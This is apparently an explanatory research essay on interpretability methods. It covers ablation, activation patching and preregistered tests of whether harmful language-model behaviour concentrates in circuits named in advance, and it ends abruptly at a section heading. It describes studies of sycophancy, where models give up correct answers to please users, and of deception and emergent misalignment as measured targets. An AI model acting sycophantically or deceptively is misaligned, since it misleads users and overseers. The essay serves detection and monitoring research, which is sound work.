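# Testing whether harmful behaviour in neural networks concentrates in pre-specified circuits

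## What the test asks and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often report that a harmful behaviour, such as lying or giving dangerous advice, depends on a small number of those parts. They usually find these parts by searching the network for the ones with the largest effect on the behaviour. Such a search always returns something, and selecting parts for their large measured effects inflates their apparent importance. A stronger claim is that the behaviour concentrates in a group of parts specified in advance. Testing that claim requires knowing what a language model consists of, how researchers interfere with its parts, and how to measure harmfulness as a number.

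### Inside a language model

Most language models today are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and then updates that list through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that later overviews still follow, including *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026). Each token's list is a running total called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its result back in, and the layers have no other way to pass information to one another. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

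Each layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads run in parallel and copy information from one token's stream into another's. For example, a head might copy a name from the start of a sentence to the point where the model has to produce it again. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of neurons, units that each compute one number. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all.

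The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head's output and keep the rest. A head is therefore a *component*, a part of a network that researchers can intervene on by itself. Neurons, connections between parts, and learned features are also components. Learned features are directions in the network's activity rather than physical units.

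A single component of a neural network can have several functions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of experiments on attention heads, reports that heads can also have more than one function. A component that contributes to a harmful behaviour may therefore also contribute to several harmless ones.

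A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. One of the best-known examples comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave unfinished sentences to GPT-2 small. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely. The 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's 144. The paper reports 1.1 percent because it counts pairs of a head and a token position, so how small a circuit sounds depends heavily on the unit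 chosen.

### Removing and replacing components

Observing a component is not enough to establish that it matters, so researchers intervene on it. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments in which removing prominent attention heads (those with high attention weights) barely reduced performance, while some inconspicuous heads proved critical.

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and recording how the output changes. The crudest method sets the contribution to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average level. They instead used the component's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which person is which but keeps information about sentence structure. A third method substitutes the component's value from a different input. *Towards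 Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that some researchers prefer this method because zeros and averages can both push the network into states it would never reach in normal use.

*Activation patching* builds on this third method. It replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another input, or from another model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component with the saved value, and checks whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark. The two prompts share their language and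 grammar, so patching a component that handles only those has no effect. Ablation alone cannot distinguish such components from the ones that handle the landmark, because it removes everything a component was doing.

The direction of a patch determines what it shows. If pasting a value from a harmful run into a harmless one produces the harm, the component is sufficient for the behaviour in that setting. If pasting a value from a harmless run into a harmful one stops the harm, the component was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. When two components must both be active, removing either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. When either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing only one does not stop it.

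### Harmful behaviour as a score

The test requires first defining the harmful behaviour as a quantity that can go up or down. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of prompts plus a rule that turns the model's output on each prompt into a number, and the same definition works for harmful behaviour.

One example is a model that gives harmful advice after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples of one narrow kind of harm sometimes makes a model harmful far more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The prompts could be ordinary questions about health or money. A human or automatic grader marks each answer as dangerous or not, and the score is the share of dangerous answers. Patching suits this case well because the researcher can copy activity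 from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model.

Another example is sycophancy, which here means making false statements to please a user. The researcher asks questions that the model answers correctly, adds a message in which the user objects, and counts how often the model gives up the right answer. A component matters for sycophancy to the extent that removing it changes this count. The researcher needs to record the direction of the change as well as its size, because a network may have components that suppress a harmful behaviour, just as GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely. Ablating those components would increase the behaviour.

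### Three possible findings

*Concentration* is the degree to which a set of components carries more of a behaviour than comparable sets of the same size. The meaning of a high value depends on how researchers chose the set. They fix the members of a *pre-specified family*, or the rule for choosing them, without using the behaviour data they test it on. A *post hoc grouping* consists of components chosen because they scored high on the behaviour under study.

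If the behaviour concentrates in a pre-specified family of components, researchers know something about the behaviour from the family's description alone. A developer can monitor those components while the model is in use. Since the rule for membership does not depend on the harm, the developer can also apply it to the next model before anyone has seen that model misbehave, though a new test is needed to show whether the finding carries over. If the developer suppresses the components to repair the model, a record of what they normally do gives some warning of what else will break. Kadem and Zheng report a case that comes close. Basile and colleagues labelled heads by the vocabulary that best explained their outputs, then suppressed 32 heads they had identified as related to toxicity. Toxic text fell by 34 to 51 percent across benchmarks, a much larger drop than suppressing random heads produced.

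The behaviour may instead concentrate in a group of components that researchers identify only afterwards. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activity of each attention head in two families of open models, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. The probes were highly accurate for only a small subset of heads, which in Gemma-3 were mostly in the middle layers. Nobody had specified those heads beforehand. A developer could still monitor them or intervene on them, and this might work well even without a theory of why those heads matter. But the developer would have to repeat the search after each round of training, and would have little reason to expect the same heads to cover kinds of sycophancy missing from the search prompts.

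The last possibility is that the behaviour is spread widely, with no small set of components responsible for most of it. Monitoring then has to rely on the model's outputs or its overall activity, and repair probably means retraining. Researchers can easily reach this finding by mistake. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names only after someone ablates the regular name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an ablated component can look less than a third as important as it is. If removing heads one at a time has little effect, the behaviour may be diffuse, or it may be concentrated in heads that have backups.

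### Twelve heads out of 144

A toy example shows why it matters whether a researcher names the heads before or after seeing the results. She takes a model with 144 heads and a score for harmful advice, ablates each head in turn, and records how far the score moves in either direction. Twelve of the heads account for 22 percent of the total movement. An equal share would be 12/144, or 8.3 percent, so these heads account for more than two and a half times their equal share.

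Suppose she had listed the 12 heads before the experiment, based on published work on what the heads do. Such lists exist for GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints one that sorts the heads of the name circuit by role. It lists heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9, for instance, as "induction heads", which pick up repeated patterns in text. If no head had any real effect on harmful advice and every measured movement were random noise following a bell curve, 12 heads named in advance would average 8.3 percent of the movement and seldom reach 13 percent, so a result of 22 percent would be very hard to attribute to chance.

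Suppose instead that she ran the experiment, sorted the heads by effect and kept the top 12. In the same imaginary network, where no head matters, the 12 largest of 144 noisy measurements make up about 22 percent of the total, so her result is what she should expect from noise. There are roughly 10^17 ways to choose 12 heads from 144, and by sorting she has picked the set with the largest total effect.

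She can rescue part of the second result by measuring the same 12 heads again on fresh prompts. If they ranked highest because of noise, their share will fall back to about 8 percent. Careful studies do something like this. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that push a model towards a wrongly repeated name, which harms its accuracy. It found candidates on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, froze the list and reported effects only on a third. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which studied deception, picked the smallest set of top-ranked heads that cut the probability of a deceptive sentence by at least half, then compared it with random sets of equal size, including sets drawn from the same layers.

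Testing a group of heads on fresh prompts and comparing it with random sets can show that its effect is real. The group is still not a pre-specified family, because its members were chosen for their scores on the behaviour. The researcher learns that some set of 12 heads matters more than others, which is true of almost any network, but not whether this holds for induction heads or any other kind of head she could have described in advance.

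### Two roots

The idea that small parts of a network produce particular behaviours goes back to work on image recognition. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weighted connections join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their examples included curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to a curve at a different angle. Shi and colleagues later named the language-model version the *circuit hypothesis*, which holds that models carry out their capabilities mainly through small subnetworks. When they tested six published circuits statistically, the four from trained models were far from random but fell short of the ideal. The hypothesis requires only that a small subnetwork exists for each capability, not that anyone could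 identify it beforehand. The claim about similarity between networks is more relevant to identifying circuits in advance, because a researcher who takes a family found in one model and tests it in another assumes that the second has comparable parts.

The test also draws on genetics. A study of a disease may measure thousands of genes, each with a weak and noisy link to the illness. The older practice was to find the genes that stood out and then look up what they had in common. In *Gene set enrichment analysis*, Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) proposed testing groups of genes that share a biological function, a location on a chromosome or a form of regulation. According to the textbook chapter *Biological Knowledge Assembly and Interpretation*, this newer approach can detect modest, coordinated changes that gene-by-gene analysis might miss.

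The schizophrenia study *Genome-wide association study followed by trans-ancestry meta-analysis identify 17 new risk loci* shows the method at full scale. The researchers downloaded 10,378 gene sets from public databases and kept the 6,194 that contained between 10 and 200 genes. They then tested whether each set's genes were more strongly linked to schizophrenia than genes outside the set. The test of a pre-specified family works the same way, with network components in place of genes and a harmful behaviour in place of the disease. Interpretability researchers can also switch a component off and see what happens, which geneticists working from such data cannot do. However, they have no shared catalogue of what the components do comparable to the gene sets the geneticists downloaded.

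### The order of the work

No published protocol appears to combine all the steps this test needs, though each step has a precedent in circuit research, genetics or studies of harmful behaviour. Researchers first write down the families of components they will test. A family may start as a rule, such as "all heads that copy earlier text", so they next label the components and decide which ones fit the rule, without consulting the harmful prompts. Then they measure the behaviour and each component's effect on it, and calculate how far the effect concentrates in each family. Next they run negative controls, which are comparisons where the effect should be absent, so finding one there reveals a fault in the test. They wait until the end to search freely for the group of components with the largest effect, which they compare with the families they named at the start.

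## Choosing the families and fixing them before the test

Choosing a family means guessing what kind of component produces the harmful behaviour. A researcher can base the guess on the network's layout, on what its components are known to do, or on earlier experiments. She then has to fix the family in a way that lets others check that she did not change it later.

### Where families come from

The simplest families follow the layout of the network: one layer, a block of layers, all the attention heads or all the MLPs. Each reflects a guess about depth or component type, for example that a model settles on a harmful answer late. The layout does not depend on what the model learns, so these families are fully independent of the harm, and together the layers cover the whole network. But the guess is vague. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied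 five open models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. Depending on the model and task, 70 to 100 percent of the errors they could locate peaked in the last quarter of the network, but so did most correct signs. These models write signs in their late layers whether the signs are right or wrong, and a harmful behaviour could likewise concentrate there because the model produces that kind of output in late layers, harmful or not.

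Grouping components by what they do gives a more specific guess. Choosing a family of heads that copy earlier text, for instance, tests the idea that the model does harm by repeating something in the prompt, such as a user's false claim. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes work on BERT, an older Google language model, in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners, with over 75 percent accuracy. The researcher needs an explicit rule for which components belong to a family. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) identifies heads that attend to the previous token by averaging, over ordinary sentences, the share of attention that each token gives to the one before it. An alternative formula gave the same results for how these heads develop during training but different results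 for where they are in the network, so the rule has to specify the formula.

A rule like this uses no harmful text, so the family is independent of the harm as long as the labels are accurate. It may still be a poor guess about where the harm arises. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes a head whose attention shifted more than any other's when the model became sycophantic but had no causal effect on the behaviour. Functional families also leave most of the network uncovered. According to *HydraHead* (2026), Voita and colleagues identified three specialised types of head and could remove most of the others with little loss of quality. That result doesn't show whether a rare harmful behaviour depends on the other heads.

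A family can also come from a circuit published for another task. The researcher then guesses that the harmful behaviour reuses components the model has for something else, such as the heads that handle names in GPT-2 small. Head numbers do not carry over between different models, so she has to find the heads in her own model that play the same role as those in the published circuit. Any gaps in that circuit will also be gaps in the family. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a circuit is generally one of several that would fit.

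Whether a family is independent of the behaviour being tested depends on which behaviour was used to find it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes early heads that carry the user's stated opinion and later heads that retrieve answers in general. The study found both groups by measuring sycophancy, so they are post hoc for a test of sycophancy in that model. But someone studying dangerous medical advice could reasonably name "opinion heads" as a family in advance.

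Sparse autoencoder features let researchers choose families by subject matter. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a few active units at a time. Each unit corresponds to a learned feature, which researchers usually label by reading the text that activates it. Choosing a family of features for drug doses would be a real guess about where bad medical advice comes from, but choosing features labelled "dangerous advice" would be nearly circular, because they got that label by responding to dangerous advice. Autoencoders rebuild the activity imperfectly, and whatever they miss belongs to no feature.

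The last source of families is a selection rule run on separate data, such as "the 16 heads whose removal most reduces copying of random text". Choosing this family is a guess that the heads that matter for copying also matter for the harmful behaviour. If the separate data are other prompts for the same harmful behaviour, the family is again a post hoc grouping. The rule's cut-off determines how much of the network the family leaves out.

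### A precedent from genetics

The schizophrenia study described earlier screened thousands of gene sets. Another, *A polygenic burden of rare disruptive mutations in schizophrenia* (Purcell, Moran and colleagues, 2014), started from one main list. It compared the protein-coding DNA of 2,536 people with schizophrenia and 2,543 people without it. When genes were tested one by one, none was significant after correction for the number of genes tested, not even the top gene, which had ten disruptive mutations in patients and none in controls.

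They had also listed 2,546 genes, about a tenth of the total, that earlier genetic studies had linked to schizophrenia. In these genes they counted 1,547 rare disruptive mutations in patients and 1,383 in controls. They tested whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the labels "patient" and "control" among people matched for ancestry, sex and laboratory batch, which gave a p-value of 1 in 10,000. They found no significant difference across all genes together, so the excess was relatively concentrated in the list. It was also small, with each mutation raising the odds of schizophrenia by about 12 percent. A second list, of 2,507 candidate genes for autism and intellectual disability, showed no significant excess after correction.

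The list was not perfectly independent of the data. One of the earlier studies had analysed the Swedish sample of more than 11,000 people from which Purcell and colleagues drew their participants, although it looked at common variants instead of rare mutations. Later work also used different people. *Schizophrenia risk conferred by rare protein-truncating variants is conserved* describes a test of 161 genes, chosen on earlier evidence, in 22,135 people from cohorts outside the earlier sequencing projects. *The molecular pathology of schizophrenia* reports that a study with 24,248 patients eventually identified ten single genes, whereas Purcell and colleagues had obtained a result from the list with about a tenth as many patients.

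### What makes a family pre-specified

The researcher has to decide what belongs to each family without using the test prompts, so she can't later merge the families that did best and present the result as a test. Purcell and colleagues combined their most enriched gene sets into one set of 1,796 genes, but they did this to study which types of mutation drove the effect, and they pointed out that the combined set was bound to show enrichment.

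She also needs a record with a date that others can trust. Researchers often commit the plan to git, a system that logs changes to files, and compute its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A published hash shows that the plan has not changed since publication, but it does not show when she wrote it, and git lets her set the date of a commit herself. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its "pre-registered" items are local records, not registered with a third party. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives a similar warning about a plan frozen in a private repository. Depositing the plan in a public registry solves the problem because the registry supplies the date.

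The plan has to predict a direction and name one primary outcome. If a researcher predicts that ablating a family will reduce the harm and the harm increases, the prediction has failed. Without a prediction, she could explain either result. The plan has to define the outcome just as precisely, because a researcher who can choose among methods after seeing the results has many chances to find one that favours the family she chose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) set out 18,480 defensible ways to find and score a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, combining seven discovery objectives, seven ablation methods, four metrics and a few further choices. A rule from software testing is also worth copying. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lets no subgroup result replace the primary outcome and gives a null result the same prominence as a positive one.

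The number of families matters because each one is another chance of a lucky result. Purcell and colleagues found nine disruptive mutations in patients and none in controls among the 28 genes of the ARC complex, a group of proteins at the synapse. This result was significant in their main analysis. But the p-value for the same data, corrected for the 153 tests in a broader analysis, was 0.17, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

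The number of random control sets also limits how small the p-value can be. The p-value is roughly the share of control sets that do at least as well as the family, counting the family itself as one of the sets. Agarwal and colleagues compared their chosen layers in one model, Phi-4, with 40 random sets of layers, so the smallest p-value they could have reached was 1/41, or 0.024. Someone testing three families might need a p-value of 1/60 (0.05 divided by three). A single layer in a 36-layer model makes a weak family because it can be compared with only 35 others.

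### Whether researchers kept to their plans

The most detailed interpretability example is Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors. They used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test, then committed the layers, six predictions and numerical pass marks to git before scoring 2,253 new cases. One prediction for Llama-3.3-70B was that at least 60 percent of determinant errors would peak at or after layer 60 of the model's 80 layers, and 79 percent did. For Phi-4, they predicted that pushing the model away from the wrong sign would fail, correcting at most 10 percent of errors, and it corrected 4 percent.

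Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 met their pass marks, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. The 23 include a steering test on Llama that they added after the freeze and labelled exploratory. They also withdrew one pass mark for Gemma-3 before measuring anything. Four of the near misses came from Gemma-3, where the new data suggested that other layers would have been a better choice, but they reported the misses instead of switching layers. The paper's preregistration appendix gives the frozen layers as 55 and 58, while the main text gives them as 58 and 60, so a reader would have to check the original commit to find out which pair was frozen.

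This is good practice, but it does not test a pre-specified family. Agarwal and colleagues chose the layers because they contributed strongly to the written sign in the first 1,000 cases. Getting the sign wrong is also not a harmful behaviour.

To guard against reinterpreting results, *Explanation Multiplicity* drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Its plan also required a dated log of every deviation, stating whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Before the freeze, the plan disclosed that a small pilot had shown the threshold rule would often find no circuit. In the full run, the rule found none in 8,279 of 15,840 combinations. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, published its plan and code. It put predictions it could not score in a third category and never counted them as passes. Frozen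 predictions fail fairly often. Of fourteen in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, seven held, four failed and three had split results.

### Size and overlap

The size of a family determines which effects it can reveal. Suppose noise shifts each head's measured effect by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation), independently of the other heads, and *k* of a family's *m* heads have a real effect δ. Adding up the *m* measurements gives a signal of *k*δ and noise of about σ√*m*, so the family stands out from chance by about

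*k*δ / (σ√*m*)

standard deviations. Take four heads whose real effects are each twice the noise. As a family of four they stand out by 4 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 30,000 tests if the noise follows a bell curve. In a family of 16, with twelve idle heads, the figure is 2 standard deviations, or once in 44 tests. In a family of 64 it is 1, or once in 6, and the researcher would miss them.

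Larger families make weak effects easier to detect. If every head has a real effect half the size of the noise, a family of four stands out by 1 standard deviation and a family of 64 by 4 standard deviations. The schizophrenia list worked this way, combining many genes that each contributed too little to notice. Very small families can also have too little data to test. *Whole-genome sequence-based association analysis of African American individuals* looked at the ten genes most strongly linked to schizophrenia in earlier work. In its own sample, four had no mutations of the relevant kind and the other six had fewer than ten each.

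Another weakness of a large family is that it will contain part of any widespread effect. In *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 71 to 100 percent of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to schizophrenia. With effects this widespread, almost any long list of genes would have some effect, so the question is whether it has more than other lists of the same length.

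When families overlap, one finding can look like several. Purcell and colleagues reported enrichment in the ARC genes and also in the PSD-95 complex, another group of synaptic proteins. Five of the nine mutations counted for ARC are also among the 17 that patients had in PSD-95 genes, so the second result is only partly new evidence. A researcher can avoid this by assigning each shared component to one family beforehand, or by repeating each test without the shared components.

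### A frozen plan for 576 heads

Suppose a researcher studies sycophancy in a chat model with 576 attention heads, 16 in each of 36 layers. She has 600 factual questions that the model answers correctly, each followed by a message in which the user insists on a particular wrong answer. The harm score is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's answer. She names three candidate families and two decoys, which are families she expects to be unrelated to switching.

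| Family | Rule: the 16 heads with the highest value of | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | loss of accuracy when the head is ablated while the model repeats random text | less switching |
| Opinion heads | attention from the last token to a speaker's stated favourite food or colour, in harmless conversations | less switching |
| Own-answer heads | attention from a new reply to the model's previous reply, in harmless conversations | more switching |
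| Decoy: verb–object heads | attention between verbs and their direct objects, in news articles | none |
| Decoy: bracket heads | attention from closing to opening brackets, in computer code | none |

Heads that attend to the previous token would be a poor decoy here because heads that copy repeated text often rely on them. Ablating the previous-token heads could also disturb the copying family.

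The rest of the plan fits on the same page:

- If a head qualifies for two families, it goes to the one in which it ranks higher, and the next head on the other list takes the empty place. The five families then cover 80 heads and leave 496 uncovered.
- The primary outcome is the sum of the changes in switching when she replaces each of a family's heads with its average output, one head at a time.
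- She compares each sum with those of 9,999 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. A candidate family passes if no more than 165 of these sets do as well in the predicted direction. That keeps its p-value below 1/60, which is the usual 1/20 shared among three families.
- She also ablates all 16 heads of each family together and compares the result with 99 random sets, in case backup heads hide the effect of single ablations. This result is secondary and cannot rescue a family that fails the primary test.
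- If the unaltered model switches on fewer than 60 of the 600 questions, she stops and reports that the behaviour was too rare to test.
- She deposits the plan, the five lists of heads, the questions and the analysis code in a public registry before running any of the 600 questions with the user's objection attached. Later changes go into a dated log.

Measuring heads one at a time takes 345,600 runs of the model (576 × 600), and evaluating the 9,999 random sets then takes only arithmetic. Ablating every random set as a group would take about six million runs for each family.

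If all three candidates fail, the test has found no concentration in copying, opinion or own-answer heads as she defined them. The behaviour could still depend on a few of the 496 heads that she did not assign to any family.

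## Labelling components when a network has no fixed annotation

To fill the five families in that plan, the researcher has to work out what the 576 heads do. A geneticist rarely has to start from nothing. A gene keeps its identity from one person to the next, so biologists can pool what they learn about it in shared databases such as the Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome, which list the processes each gene takes part in. These databases have gaps, and curators keep revising them. Kendiukhov (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* that biologists tend to study genes that are already well known, so the databases also lean towards those genes. Even so, geneticists who test the same gene set are testing the same genes.

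Training starts from random numbers, so a network's components take on new roles each time it is trained, even on the same text. Each new network therefore needs its own annotation, a record of what each component does. This record can be wrong in several ways, most of which researchers have measured.

### One unit, several roles

Neurons are the easiest units to list because they are part of the network's design. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron for cat faces and car fronts described earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random sparse autoencoder features by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025),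 a survey of labelling methods, explains that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is hard to assign to a family. Suppose a neuron responds to both drug names and football scores. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate it most may notice one of these and miss the other, but ablating the neuron removes both responses. Her label may also depend on which texts she reads. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, in which some neurons seemed to have a clear meaning only because researchers had looked at their activity on a single dataset.

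Polysemantic neurons can still be good units for measuring effects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". They kept about 200 neurons, counting each one separately at each token, and replaced each remaining neuron's activity with its average. The model still matched verbs almost perfectly, so a circuit of neurons can be about as small as one of autoencoder features. But they picked those neurons for their effect on the task, and a family that a researcher assembles from labels might do much worse.

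### Feature dictionaries that differ between runs

Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get features that each have one meaning. An autoencoder's features form its dictionary, and a second training run on the same data can produce a different dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same part of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the rebuilt activity. An algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0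 for two at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 percent of the features passed. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 percent did. At those rates, about seven members of a typical 16-feature family would reappear in a second dictionary of the small model, and about five in a second dictionary of the larger model. One feature that failed to match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Training more dictionaries helped only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

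*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and only 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable features barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones.

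This is less reassuring for a test of harmful behaviour than for ordinary text. Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. A feature that matters only when a model gives dangerous advice would also be active rarely, and removing it would barely affect predictions on ordinary text even if it were essential to that advice.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that increasingly large dictionaries recover the same underlying features, starting with the most common, which challenges the view that dictionaries are unstable. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained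 on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues asked whether the features of small dictionaries also appear in larger ones, and small dictionaries hold mostly common features. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries with each other and found less overlap as dictionaries grew. In their data, too, the features that fired most often were the ones that recurred in every run. A family of features for percentages is therefore fairly likely to recur in another dictionary, while a family for overdoses of a particular drug may not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers always report how many features recur across seeds.

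Dictionaries can also be made more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the model's activity less accurately. They had more success pooling features from several runs and building a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most, with almost no loss of accuracy.

They also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same subspace, a limited set of directions within the model's activity. Two dictionaries can divide this subspace differently, just as a route can be described by north and east or by north-east and south-east. A researcher could name the whole subspace as her family and ablate it at once. Her test would then not depend on which features one run happened to find, but her hypothesis about what causes the harm would be much vaguer.

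### Labels that predict activity poorly

A dictionary typically contains between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models. One model reads the texts on which a component is most active and writes a description, such as "references to the 1980s". A second model uses the description to predict the component's activity on other texts, and the score measures how well its predictions correlate with the real activity.

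In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 labels, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels were often too broad, and they change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them. Labels for autoencoder features did better, but on an easier test. Paulo and Belrose checked labels against 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5.

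A high label score does not guarantee that the label describes anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and labels for the resulting features could still score highly. The features rarely recurred from one seed to the next, so checking their stability revealed a failure that the label scores did not.

Wrong labels mostly make a test miss real effects. By the formula in the last section, a family of 16 heads whose real effects are each as large as the noise stands out from chance by 4 standard deviations. If half the labels are wrong and the mislabelled heads have no effect, it stands out by only 2. Errors unrelated to the harmful behaviour will not create concentration where none exists. But a family may fail the test because of its labels, so the researcher needs to check a sample of the labels on fresh harmless text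 before she can learn much from a negative result.

### Whether one task has one circuit

Researchers can label components by their membership in a published circuit, for example by calling a head in the copying circuit a copying head. This assumes that the task has a single circuit and that a search will find it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tests the assumption on a simple task. The input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed set as a control. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

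The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. This did not necessarily mean that the models handled the tokens differently, because connections that the search had found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also returned different connections. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

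A head's absence from one published circuit is weak evidence that the head plays no part in the task. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the prompts and found real differences. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

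In one task, the model must name the object in a given box after a list of objects and boxes. A circuit's faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition was useless for the box task, scoring -0.17. When they searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined parts of two circuits.

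In the same way, a family might be central to harmful advice about medicine and irrelevant to harmful advice about money, and a score averaged over the two would look like a weak effect on both. The researcher can guard against this by listing the kinds of prompts in her plan and testing them both separately and together.

### Roles that move during training

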